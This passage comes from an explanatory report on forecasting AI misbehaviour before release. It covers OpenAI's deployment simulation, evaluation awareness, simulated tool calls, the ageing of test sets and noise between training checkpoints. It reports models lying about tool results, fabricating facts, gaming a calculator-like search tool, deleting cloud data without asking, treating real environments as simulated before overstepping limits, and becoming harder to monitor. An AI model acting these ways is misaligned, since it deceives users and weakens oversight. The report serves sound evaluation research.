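1. Draw user messages at random from the old model's recent logs. For each one, keep the prefix, meaning the conversation up to and including that message, and remove everything later.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, with tools and settings as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit over these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
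4. Add any important discoveries to the list of tracked behaviours, freeze the AI judge's instructions for each one, and use the share of replies it flags as the predicted rate.
5. After release, run the same frozen judges on the new model's real traffic and compare the results.

The forecast for a behaviour is

$$\hat r = \sum_h p_{\text{old}}(h)\, q_{\text{new}}(h)$$

where $h$ ranges over prefixes, $p_{\text{old}}(h)$ is a prefix's share of the old model's traffic, and $q_{\text{new}}(h)$ is the probability that the new model's next reply shows the behaviour. The real rate after release has the same form, but with the mix of conversations that people have with the new model. The forecast is therefore accurate if people use both models in the same way and the new model behaves the same in the simulation as in the product.

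The first step draws messages rather than conversations, so a conversation with 40 user messages is 20 times as likely to supply a prefix as one with two. OpenAI reports its rates per 100,000 replies, not per conversation.

### The test on four GPT-5 models

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers also excluded:

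- Temporary Chats
- OpenAI employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise
- API traffic
- traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- conversations with file attachments

The forecasts and the real rates both come from this part of the traffic, so the test doesn't show how well the method would predict failures in other traffic, such as a company's document processing.

The GPT-5.4 evaluation covered 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or sexual content, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking judged every reply.

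They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. The first uses the previous model's rates as its forecasts. The second uses Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made up of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. To turn its scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the logarithms of the test scores and real rates of three earlier models. With only three points per line, this method is a fairly weak baseline for predicting exact rates.

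The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later predictions. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a blog post about the same work, simply calls them pre-registered.

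The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
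| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |

### How good the forecasts were

Deployment simulation did best at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across the three releases, the rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10, so the simulation's advantage is less certain than the percentages suggest. Across all tracked categories with changes this large, the simulation got the direction right 84% of the time.

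Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. This makes the predictions look more accurate than they are, because some of these behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, and any method that separates common behaviours from rare ones will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's rates as the prediction.

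The main registered test compared these two methods directly. It scored each forecast $p$ by how improbable it made the real outcome:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of sampled replies, $K$ is the number that the judge flagged, and lower scores are better. In 11 of the 20 categories, the simulation scored better than the assumption that nothing changes, but it did not score better on average (p = 0.66), so the test gives no evidence of an overall gain.

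The average depends heavily on the most common behaviours. The simulation did worst relative to the simpler method on fabricated facts, but it beat that method by almost as much on lying about tools. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have done better on average. The researchers also found that they had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting this made the simpler method look much better and raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

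OpenAI emphasises the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In 8 of them, the simulation came closer to the new rate than the previous rate did. But the previous rate is off by at least that factor in all 11 by definition, and nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much. In the 9 categories that changed less, the simulation came closer in only 3. A developer could still reasonably prefer the simulation, because large changes matter most to a release decision and the previous rate can never predict one.

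The simulation scored better than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't count this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. The predictions they registered before release were not significantly better than those of either simpler method.

The largest error was on calculator hacking (using a search tool as a calculator), where the forecast was 21 times too low. A developer who relied on it would have expected the behaviour to almost disappear, but it more than tripled. In the blog post, OpenAI gives a median error of 1.5-fold and describes the worst errors as "roughly 10x larger", which would make them about 15-fold. OpenAI doesn't explain why this differs from the paper's 21-fold, but "roughly 10x" may just be a round figure for large errors in general.

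Calculator hacking is also the only new kind of misbehaviour on which the audit could be tested. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers report that auditing simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have revealed it before release, even though those replies started from conversations with GPT-5. An audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kinds of misbehaviour. One success on a fairly common behaviour is weak evidence that the audit would catch others.

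### Environment error and prefix error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own logs. Write $r_{5.4 \to 5.2}$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 replays GPT-5.2's logs, $r_{5.4 \to 5.4}$ for the rate when it replays its own, and $r_{5.4}$ for its real rate. Then

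$$\frac{r_{5.4 \to 5.2}}{r_{5.4}} = \frac{r_{5.4 \to 5.4}}{r_{5.4}} \times \frac{r_{5.4 \to 5.2}}{r_{5.4 \to 5.4}}$$

The first factor on the right is the environment error. Both rates use the same model and conversations, so apart from noise, they can differ only because of the surrounding software and tools. The second factor is the prefix error, which comes from using the old model's conversations. The two errors can cancel by luck. For example, if the simulated environment halves a rate and the older prefixes double it, the forecast will be exactly right.

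The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies through different software than ChatGPT uses, and they have since fixed this. Tools are another likely cause, since they often depend on things outside the conversation that keep changing. This is fairly good news for the method, because a developer can repair software more easily than predict how users will change. The choice of dates also affects the prefix error, since misbehaviour rates vary during a model's deployment.

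OpenAI has kept using the method, though its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that the estimates sometimes have significant biases. It also notes that they describe the model without the other layers of protection, so rates in the product should be lower. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median environment error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour, though several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise.

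OpenAI now compares simulations of the new and old models, so that a bias common to both cancels out. With this method, it predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent completed work about 30% less often. But it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation software had changed too much since then. Rerunning the old forecast with the new software would test the current method, but to check whether its published predictions came true, a developer has to preserve the old measurement procedure until the real data arrive.

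### Whether the model can tell it is in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results will look better than its behaviour in use. Replaying past conversations should reduce this problem because real users wrote the prompts.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each finished transcript and classified it as real use or an evaluation. One monitor checked the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, and another checked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how people oversee or grade the model. The table gives the paper's rates for each measure.

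| Source of transcripts | Detector says "evaluation" | Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100.00% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (maths) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
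| OpenAI-Proof QA | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The detector flagged 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each traditional test but only about 5% of real or simulated traffic. It seemed to rely mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in real traffic came largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

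A detector asked whether a transcript is a test may pick up cues that a model working on a task ignores. On AIME, for example, the detector identified almost every transcript as a test, but the model rarely reasoned about graders. The other two columns are therefore probably more relevant to how a model behaves, and in those columns too the simulated traffic looks much like real traffic.

However, these are averages over ordinary chats. Conversations in which a model could do serious harm may look much more like tests than a recipe request does, but they would be too rare to affect the average much.

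Evaluation awareness also doesn't always mean that bad behaviour in a test is harmless. Transformer, a news site about AI, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, so it might not carry out the same attacks in the real world. But the institute also noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before overstepping their limits.

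### Simulating tools

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one session to read files, change them or contact other services. It is often impossible to recreate all of these files and services as they were at the time. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI instead has another language model make up the result of each tool call.

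The researchers tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, all from a part of the traffic for which they had the complete state of the code. The simulating model had four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical result, including failures such as a lost connection
- a copy of the code from the time of the session, in which it could run commands
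- a database of tool calls and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

GPT-5.4 then served as a discriminator, with instructions to pick the real session when given a real and a simulated ending to the same one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. Guessing would give 50%.

How realistic this makes the simulation depends on how good the discriminator is. GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the discriminator, and the researchers refined the instructions for both roles over eight rounds. OpenAI later tested replays by GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same model as the discriminator, and it picked the simulated session as the real one only 42% of the time. The newer model may have noticed flaws that GPT-5.4 missed, but the replayed sessions were also different.

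A replayed session can also look real and still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself checks the rates more directly, and it gave rates close to those in real internal use. The method also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring inside OpenAI found increases of similar size, which is encouraging. However, some of the replayed sessions came from a nearly finished version of Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based only on the old model's sessions.

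OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. It also reports a decrease in Astra's monitorability, which is how well a monitor can infer a model's behaviour from its reasoning. Sol's monitor read the model's reasoning to judge misbehaviour. If Astra's monitor did the same, some of the drop in flags could be due to misbehaviour it missed.

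### WildChat as a stand-in for private logs

Outside evaluators can replay public conversations instead. The researchers tested this by having GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations, then comparing the results with real ChatGPT traffic. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent OpenAI logs. Replaying WildChat also identified which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The method is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to choose reliably between two similar models.

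Sheahan and Carroll repeated the analysis with five models and 19 categories. Rates from WildChat had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories they consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background. A few very large errors probably account for much of this, since nearly all the predictions were within that range. Still, an outside evaluator should put little trust in WildChat's rates for these categories.

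Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, which OpenAI's judges use to decide, for example, whether the model knew a claim was false. In the paper, hiding the reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold. Sheahan and Carroll give 3.6-fold and 4.0-fold, and attribute the difference to including two more models, o3 and GPT-5. The average increase is small, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

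All these checks use OpenAI's models. WildChat consists of conversations with older ChatGPT models, so it may be less useful for predicting how other companies' models behave.

### Limits and outside evidence

Each replay stops after one reply, so the user never reacts to the new model. The old model also wrote all the earlier replies. For example, a new model that tends to encourage delusions from the first message may appear safer than it is if the old model kept the replayed conversation sensible for 20 messages.

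For GPT-5.4, this problem seems to have been moderate. Using conversations from its own logs, which it had shaped itself, instead of GPT-5.2's would have changed the forecasts by at most about 2.5-fold. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

The method also depends on its judges, and the check after release can't reveal most of their mistakes. If a judge misses half of all hateful replies in both the simulation and real traffic, the forecast will still look accurate. The reported accuracy therefore measures how well the method predicts the rates the judge finds, which may differ from the true rates. A judge's errors can also differ between models. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations had led the judge to flag fabricated facts where there were none, possibly more often for one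 model than for the other.

OpenAI developed the method, chose the categories and checked the forecasts against data that outsiders can't see. No one seems to have replicated the work independently yet, and a full replication would need another company's logs. The closest outside work is *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), which tested customer-service agents at the bank Nubank. It used AI models to play the customers instead of replaying logs, so the simulated customers could react to each new reply.

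Across four versions of one agent, failure rates in the simulation had a correlation of 0.74 with those in real use. With only four versions, a correlation this strong would appear by chance about a quarter of the time, but the simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions. The artificial customers wrote at least 200 words in 15% of conversations, while real customers did so in 0.1%. Alcobaça and colleagues also ran live experiments, in which two changes that had passed the simulation let more customers solve their problem without asking for a human. This supports using simulation to screen new versions, but it is little evidence of whether replayed logs can predict the rate of a rare failure.

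Replay also can't include uses that only the new model makes possible. Suppose a new version of the hypothetical assistant can work on a coding project overnight, which no earlier version could do. These projects soon make up 10% of its use and fail 5% of the time, while everything else still fails 0.43% of the time. The overall failure rate is about 0.89%, but a replay of last month's logs would give an estimate of 0.43%, however many conversations it included. The developer would have to write new test inputs for overnight projects or collect them from a small group of early users.

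## The period from which inputs and measurements are taken

Replaying last month's logs tests a new model on the way people used the old one that month, but the developer usually wants to know how the new model will behave in the months after release. Survey methodologists use the term "reference period" for the span of time that data describe. A failure rate of 0.43% could refer to a day, a quarter or a product's whole history, so it needs a stated reference period as well as a stated population.

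The US Census Bureau (2019) distinguishes point-in-time estimates from period estimates. The long form of the 2000 census gave point-in-time estimates, which described the population as of 1 April. The bureau's American Community Survey collects answers continuously and gives period estimates, which describe 12 or 60 months as a whole. A failure rate from a month of logs is also a period estimate, and it may not match the rate on any single day of that month.

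### Three dates

Every evaluation has a date when people wrote the inputs, a date when the evaluator ran the model, and a future period that the evaluator wants to describe. Evaluators often report only the date they ran the model.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4, which used prefixes from conversations between 11 December 2025 and 31 January 2026. The target period was 12 to 26 March 2026, so the prefixes were on average about ten weeks older than the conversations being predicted. The revised forecast is dated 20 April, after the target period had ended.

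The date of the inputs determines the mix of uses that the estimate reflects, and the date of the run determines which version of the system answers. The longer the gap between the inputs and the target period, the more time people have to change what they ask.

Inputs can also be out of date by the time of the run. Suppose a user asked in January who would probably win an election in February. If an evaluator replays the question in March and the model can search the web, it can look up the winner. A judge who expects a cautious forecast might then mark a correct answer as overconfident.

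### What people remember and what logs record

Much of the survey research on reference periods is about memory, since surveys usually have to ask people what they did. In *Response Effects in Surveys*, Sudman and Bradburn (1974) describe two errors that work in opposite directions. Respondents forget some events (omission) and remember others as more recent than they were (telescoping), for example by placing a doctor's visit from three weeks ago in the past seven days.

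They combine the two in a model of the relative error in the number of events people report over a period of length $t$:

$$a e^{-kt}\left(1 + \frac{\log_{10}(ct)}{t}\right) - 1$$

Here $a$ allows for events that people never knew about or don't want to admit, $k$ is the speed of forgetting, and $c$ is the strength of telescoping. For grocery shopping, Sudman and Bradburn suggest $a = 1$, $k = 0.1$ and $c = 4$, with time in weeks. With these values, people would report 44% too many purchases for the past week, about the right number for the past three weeks, and 46% too few for the past eight. A total can therefore be right even when many individual reports are wrong. Sudman and Bradburn checked the model against only a few data points, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

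Researchers can remove most telescoping with bounded recall. They interview people twice, remind them at the second interview of what they reported at the first, and ask only about events since then. In a study of home repairs that Sudman and Bradburn describe, people without this reminder reported 15% to 40% more jobs over one month. The exact figure depends on how much repeated interviewing itself lowers the number people report. *Telescoping Error in Recalled Food Consumption* (2022) tested the method by randomly assigning households in Addis Ababa to one visit or two. Households visited once reported 16% higher food consumption than those visited twice (95% interval: 7.4% to 25.9%).

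Neither memory error affects a log, because the log has a date for every conversation. But logs can also be missing conversations. If users delete old conversations from time to time, one from three months ago is more likely to be missing than one from last week, because there has been more time to delete it.

Both memory errors also affect surveys of users. In the earlier example, 35% of the hypothetical assistant's users encounter at least one failure in a month. If people asked about the past month also count failures from the two weeks before it, 48% will report one. If they also forget half of all failures, 28% will. Telescoping can also lead an evaluator to blame an updated model for a failure that happened before the update.

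*Measuring Household Spending and Payment Habits* found that people's answers depend greatly on the length of the period they are asked about and on whether it is a "typical" period or a specific one. Asking how often an assistant is usually wrong may therefore give a very different result from asking how often it was wrong in the past seven days.

A user who rates a reply straight after reading it has little to remember, and the product can store the date of the rating. A survey in December about how satisfied people were in June is much harder to interpret. Sudman and Bradburn note that answers about past attitudes mix real changes of attitude with memory errors, and that researchers can't separate the two.

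### Seasons and days of the week

Seasonality affects both logs and surveys. Suppose that in December the hypothetical assistant's coding tasks fall from 15% to 10% of use, while long personal conversations rise from 5% to 8%. The overall failure rate rises from 0.43% to 0.50%, even though the model hasn't changed. A developer who tests in December and releases in January could mistake the failure rate's return to normal for an improvement in the model.

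A full year of data averages out seasonal variation but may be a poor guide to any one month. Hitczenko (2013), in *Optimal Recall Period Length in Consumer Payment Surveys*, makes this point about surveys and notes that it holds even if people remember the whole year perfectly. A more practical problem for AI developers is that a year of logs will often include conversations with several models.

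Weekly cycles are easier to handle. Hitczenko used payment diaries that 2,468 Americans each kept for three days in autumn 2012. Card payments rose on Fridays and Saturdays, and people wrote fewer cheques at weekends. The diaries covered little more than October, which the survey's designers chose because it has no major holidays. Hitczenko warns against extrapolating to other months.

Suppose the hypothetical assistant fails in 0.35% of conversations on weekdays and 0.63% at weekends, with equal traffic every day. The weekly average is 0.43%. An evaluator who samples from Monday to Friday gets 0.35%, and one who samples ten days starting on a Saturday gets 0.46%. A 30-day window is off by at most about 0.01 percentage points, because only two days of the week are counted an extra time. Sampling whole weeks removes this error and has no drawback.

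### Long and short windows

A longer window usually contains more data, but the data are older. The American Community Survey publishes both one-year and five-year estimates for this reason. The five-year estimates have smaller margins of error but are less current, and the Census Bureau (2020) calls the choice between them a matter of judgment.

A simple model makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose a failure rate near $p$ changes by $b$ each week, and an evaluator labels $n$ random conversations from each of the last $L$ weeks. The average conversation in the window is $L/2$ weeks old. If the evaluator uses the average failure rate as a forecast for $h$ weeks from now, the size of the bias and the variance are

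$$\text{bias} = b\left(\frac{L}{2} + h\right), \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{p(1-p)}{nL}$$

The typical total error is the square root of the sum of the variance and the squared bias. Hitczenko judges recall periods by the same sum and points out that a larger sample reduces only the variance.

The table gives the errors, in percentage points, for a forecast four weeks ahead with 5,000 labels a week and a failure rate of 0.43% that rises by 0.01 percentage points a week.

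| Window | Bias | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| 4 weeks | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0.076 |
| 12 weeks | 0.100 | 0.027 | 0.104 |

The best window is just under four weeks. The one-week and twelve-week windows have almost the same total error, but the error is mostly noise at one week and mostly bias at twelve. The margin of error reflects noise but not bias, so the twelve-week result looks more than three times as precise as the one-week result but is no more accurate.

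The advantage of four weeks over one depends on having more labels. A popular assistant may have millions of conversations a week, so the limit is often the number of labels the evaluator can afford. If the evaluator has 20,000 labels to spread over any window, the standard error is 0.046 points for every window, but the total error rises from 0.065 for one week to 0.076 for four and 0.110 for twelve. With a fixed number of labels, the most recent data always gives the lowest total error in this model. The model leaves out the risk that the latest week was unusual, which is a good reason to use at least a few weeks.

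An evaluator could also fit a line to the weekly rates and extend it to the target date. With twelve weeks of data, this removes the bias if the trend stays straight. But it also raises the standard error from 0.027 points to 0.082, which makes the forecast slightly worse than the plain four-week average. The slope would have a standard error of about 0.008 points a week, nearly as large as the trend. An evaluator will therefore rarely know $b$ well and should check how the forecast changes under a few plausible values.

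Moving averages react slowly when a failure rate jumps. If the assistant's failure rate doubles this month from 0.43% to 0.86%, a 12-month average rises by only 0.04 points. The average can also change because old data drops out of it. The Census Bureau's *Period Estimates in the American Community Survey* (2022) explains that the 2015–2019 and 2016–2020 estimates share four years of data, so the difference between them comes largely from dropping 2015 and adding 2020. A developer's 12-month average could therefore improve this month just because a bad month from last year is no longer included.

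### Variation within one deployment

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* used conversations from a long period because the researchers expected this to cover more kinds of use and be less sensitive to the season. They later concluded that the most recent conversations might have been better.

They reached this view by comparing weekly rates of misbehaviour for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They left out weeks with unusually few conversations, as well as GPT-5.4, whose data did not cover a comparable part of its deployment. The median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, so for a typical kind of misbehaviour, the choice of weeks could matter more than the choice of model.

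Most categories change more during a deployment than between deployments, but a new model can still cause the biggest jumps. Above the 75th percentile, differences between successive models were larger than differences within a deployment. The rate of hateful content, for example, rose from 11.4 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 38.0 with GPT-5.1.

Some of the variation within a deployment may come from OpenAI's updates to system prompts and other adjustments made while the models were in use. The weekly rates can't separate the effects of these changes from the effects of changes in what people asked. Chance probably adds some variation too, since a single week has few cases of a rare behaviour. More recent prefixes would help only with the variation from changes in use.

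A comparison between two models needs to give the dates of each model's measurements. If a developer compares the new model's first two weeks with the old model's average over three months, part of the difference may come from the old model's early weeks. Comparing the new model with the old model's last few weeks reduces this problem, though the season may still have changed.

### Repeating the same questions on different days

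The same inputs can produce different results on different days. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days. In the main task, the chatbots scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5.

Two answers from the same configuration on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average. Answers from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev thinks question order is a more likely cause of this further difference than daily drift, because the order changed every day but was the same for both runs within a day. One more day of news could hardly change a judgment about something a president did years ago. The design can't fully separate the two explanations.

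After the first day, the differences grew slowly for four of the five configurations, by 0.06 to 0.14 points over the next 24 days. The fifth, from Mistral, changed much more, mostly at once when the service changed halfway through the month.

Claude Opus 5 also gave much more neutral scores on five days in one week, and Vasilyev could not find out why. At its highest effort setting, it gave a score of zero 14.3% of the time on those days, compared with 2.5% on the four other days before 22 September. Anyone who tested it only on one of those five days would have described it as far more neutral than it was for the rest of the month.

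Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for regular cycles in a model's scores. From August to October 2025, they gave one dated version of GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours, collecting 6,930 answers. The average score was 0.632 out of 1, with no significant trend over the three months. They attribute about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly cycles, which together moved the average score by up to 0.139 from peak to trough.

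If this is right, someone who always runs tests on Tuesday mornings could get a consistently wrong average. But single answers varied so much that an average of ten has a standard error of about 0.08 from chance alone. Tschisgale and Wulff found peaks at 21.0 and 30.9 hours, but no clear peak at 24 hours. They attribute these peaks to a daily cycle that changes over the week, which should give peaks at 21.0 and 28.0 hours. The study tested only one model on one task, so the result is a reason to check for cycles but doesn't establish that other models have them.

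Spreading the same number of runs over a week or two takes little extra effort and limits the effect of a single unusual day. The evaluator should also shuffle the order of the questions in every run and keep each day's results separate. If the service changes halfway through, an overall average won't accurately describe either the old system or the new one, but the daily results will show when the change happened.

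### How test sets age

A fixed test set has a reference period too, which is the time when people wrote its questions and answers. Over time, some of the answers go out of date. Suppose a set has 1,000 factual questions, and the correct answers to 60 of them have changed since someone wrote the answer key. Two models each know 90% of the facts, but one knows the current facts and the other knows the facts as they were when the key was written. The model with the older facts scores 90%. The model with the current facts scores about 84.6%, because its up-to-date answers to those 60 questions don't match the key.

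Adding a date to each question, such as "as of June 2024", makes the old answer key correct again. But the question then tests the model's knowledge of that date, and most users want to know what is true now. To test current knowledge, evaluators have to recheck the answers regularly. Coding tasks also become outdated when the software libraries they rely on change.

A test set can also leak into training data, when a developer trains a model on web pages that contain its questions or answers. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy on questions it has not seen, $m$ its accuracy on leaked ones, and $c$ the share of the test that has leaked. The measured accuracy is

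$$(1-c)\,a + c\,m$$

If a fifth of the test has leaked, and the model gets 95% of the leaked questions and 70% of the new ones right, it scores 75%. Leakage can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose the hypothetical assistant fails in 4% of long personal conversations, but a third of the test conversations have leaked and it has learned to handle those perfectly. Its measured failure rate is then 2.7%.

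Dated questions help to detect leakage. If a model's training data end in January, the model can't have trained on a question that someone first wrote in March. A lower score on the March questions doesn't prove leakage, though, because they might just be harder. To check this, an evaluator can include an older model whose training ended before either set of questions existed:

| Model | Old questions | New questions | Drop |
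|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, trained before both sets | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| Newer model, trained between the two sets | 80% | 66% | 14 points |

In this invented example, the older model can't have seen either set, so its 8-point drop suggests that the new questions are harder. The newer model dropped 6 points more, which may be due to leakage. The comparison assumes that harder questions lower both models' scores by the same amount, which is only roughly true.

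The method also requires knowing when a model's training data end, and asking the model is unreliable. In Vasilyev's study, Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as its knowledge cutoff but gave August 2026 on six days, possibly because the service was running a different model under the same name. A model with web search can also find published answers during the test, however recent the questions are.

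### Refreshing a test set

Some evaluators regularly replace old questions with new ones. This limits leakage, keeps the answers current and lets them include new kinds of use, such as longer tasks for coding agents. It also makes scores from different editions harder to compare. If a model scores 74% on the spring edition of a test and its successor scores 78% on the autumn edition, the successor may have scored higher only because the autumn questions were easier.

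Running both models on both editions solves this while the older model remains available. Otherwise, an evaluator can keep some questions in every edition as anchors. Suppose a third model scores 60% on the anchors both times, but 70% on the other spring questions and 75% on the other autumn ones. If the model hasn't changed, the new questions are about 5 points easier for it. Anchors work best if the evaluator keeps them private, because they stay in use longest and so have the most time to leak. An outside company that serves the model will still receive them with every test, so even private anchors need replacing eventually.

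New questions also take a lot of work to write and check, so a frequently refreshed set tends to be small. With 100 questions, a score of 75% has a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for 1,000 questions. Pooling several editions reduces the error but brings back older questions, which is the same trade-off as in choosing a window for logs.

A question's date can also be misleading. A new question may be an old one with the numbers changed, so a model may have seen nearly the same problem in training. Recent questions aren't necessarily typical of current use, either. An exam from last month may contain no leaked questions, but conversations from two years ago could still be a better sample of what people ask an assistant.

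Old questions are still useful for studying changes in a model. If each version gets the same inputs, a change in the result can't come from a change in what people ask. An evaluator with enough money can use both a fixed set to compare versions and a recent sample of traffic to estimate how often users encounter a failure.

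## Which training checkpoint is tested

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, and the developer periodically saves a copy, called a checkpoint or snapshot. The released model is usually one of the last checkpoints, but some of the test results reported at launch come from earlier ones.

Developers have practical reasons for testing early. A trial with human participants can take weeks, and if it reveals a problem after training has ended, the developer must delay the release, train the model further or rely on filters. Developers also need some results before their own staff use the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models must now pass an alignment evaluation before the company makes them widely available to employees as coding agents. Testing earlier leaves more time for fixes, but every fix changes the weights, so the results no longer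 describe the current model.

### Noise between neighbouring checkpoints

A model's scores go up and down from one checkpoint to the next, even near the end of training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a one-billion-parameter model at its last 30 checkpoints. Its accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged over 1.7 percentage points. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, that range implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.

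They define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of the last $n$ checkpoints' scores, divided by their mean:

$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{\bar m}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - \bar m)^2}$$

Here $m_i$ is the score of checkpoint $i$ and $\bar m$ is the average. Scores of 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 have a noise of about 4%.

Averaging a model's scores over its final checkpoints reduces the noise in its result. Heineman and colleagues tested this on a common way of choosing training data, in which a developer trains small models on different datasets and uses the best dataset for a large model. When scores were averaged over 30 benchmarks, comparing two small models correctly predicted which of two large models would be better 68.9% of the time. Averaging over checkpoints as well raised this to 71.3%. On most individual benchmarks the gain was under one percentage point, and on a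 few the accuracy fell slightly. Averaging over checkpoints also helped to predict, partway through training, which of two models would score higher at the end.

Another remedy is to replace right-or-wrong scoring with the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. This greatly reduced the noise relative to the differences between models, especially in maths and coding. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, and a safety evaluator usually wants to know how often the model fails, not the probability it assigns to one reference answer.

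An average over checkpoints describes a stage of training rather than the single checkpoint that users get. Suppose the hypothetical assistant's last five checkpoints fail in 3.4%, 4.5%, 3.9%, 4.6% and 3.6% of long personal conversations. If training continues without a trend, the average of 4% is the best guess for the next checkpoint. If the developer releases the fifth checkpoint and has measured its rate precisely, users will encounter failures in 3.6% of those conversations. With only 500 test conversations per checkpoint, however, each rate has a standard error of nearly 0.9 percentage points, so the differences could easily be sampling noise.

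Choosing the checkpoint with the best score biases that score upward. Suppose five checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best score will be about 1.2 points above the average, and the chosen checkpoint will probably do worse on new questions. Testing it again on new questions gives an unbiased score.

### Training the same model twice

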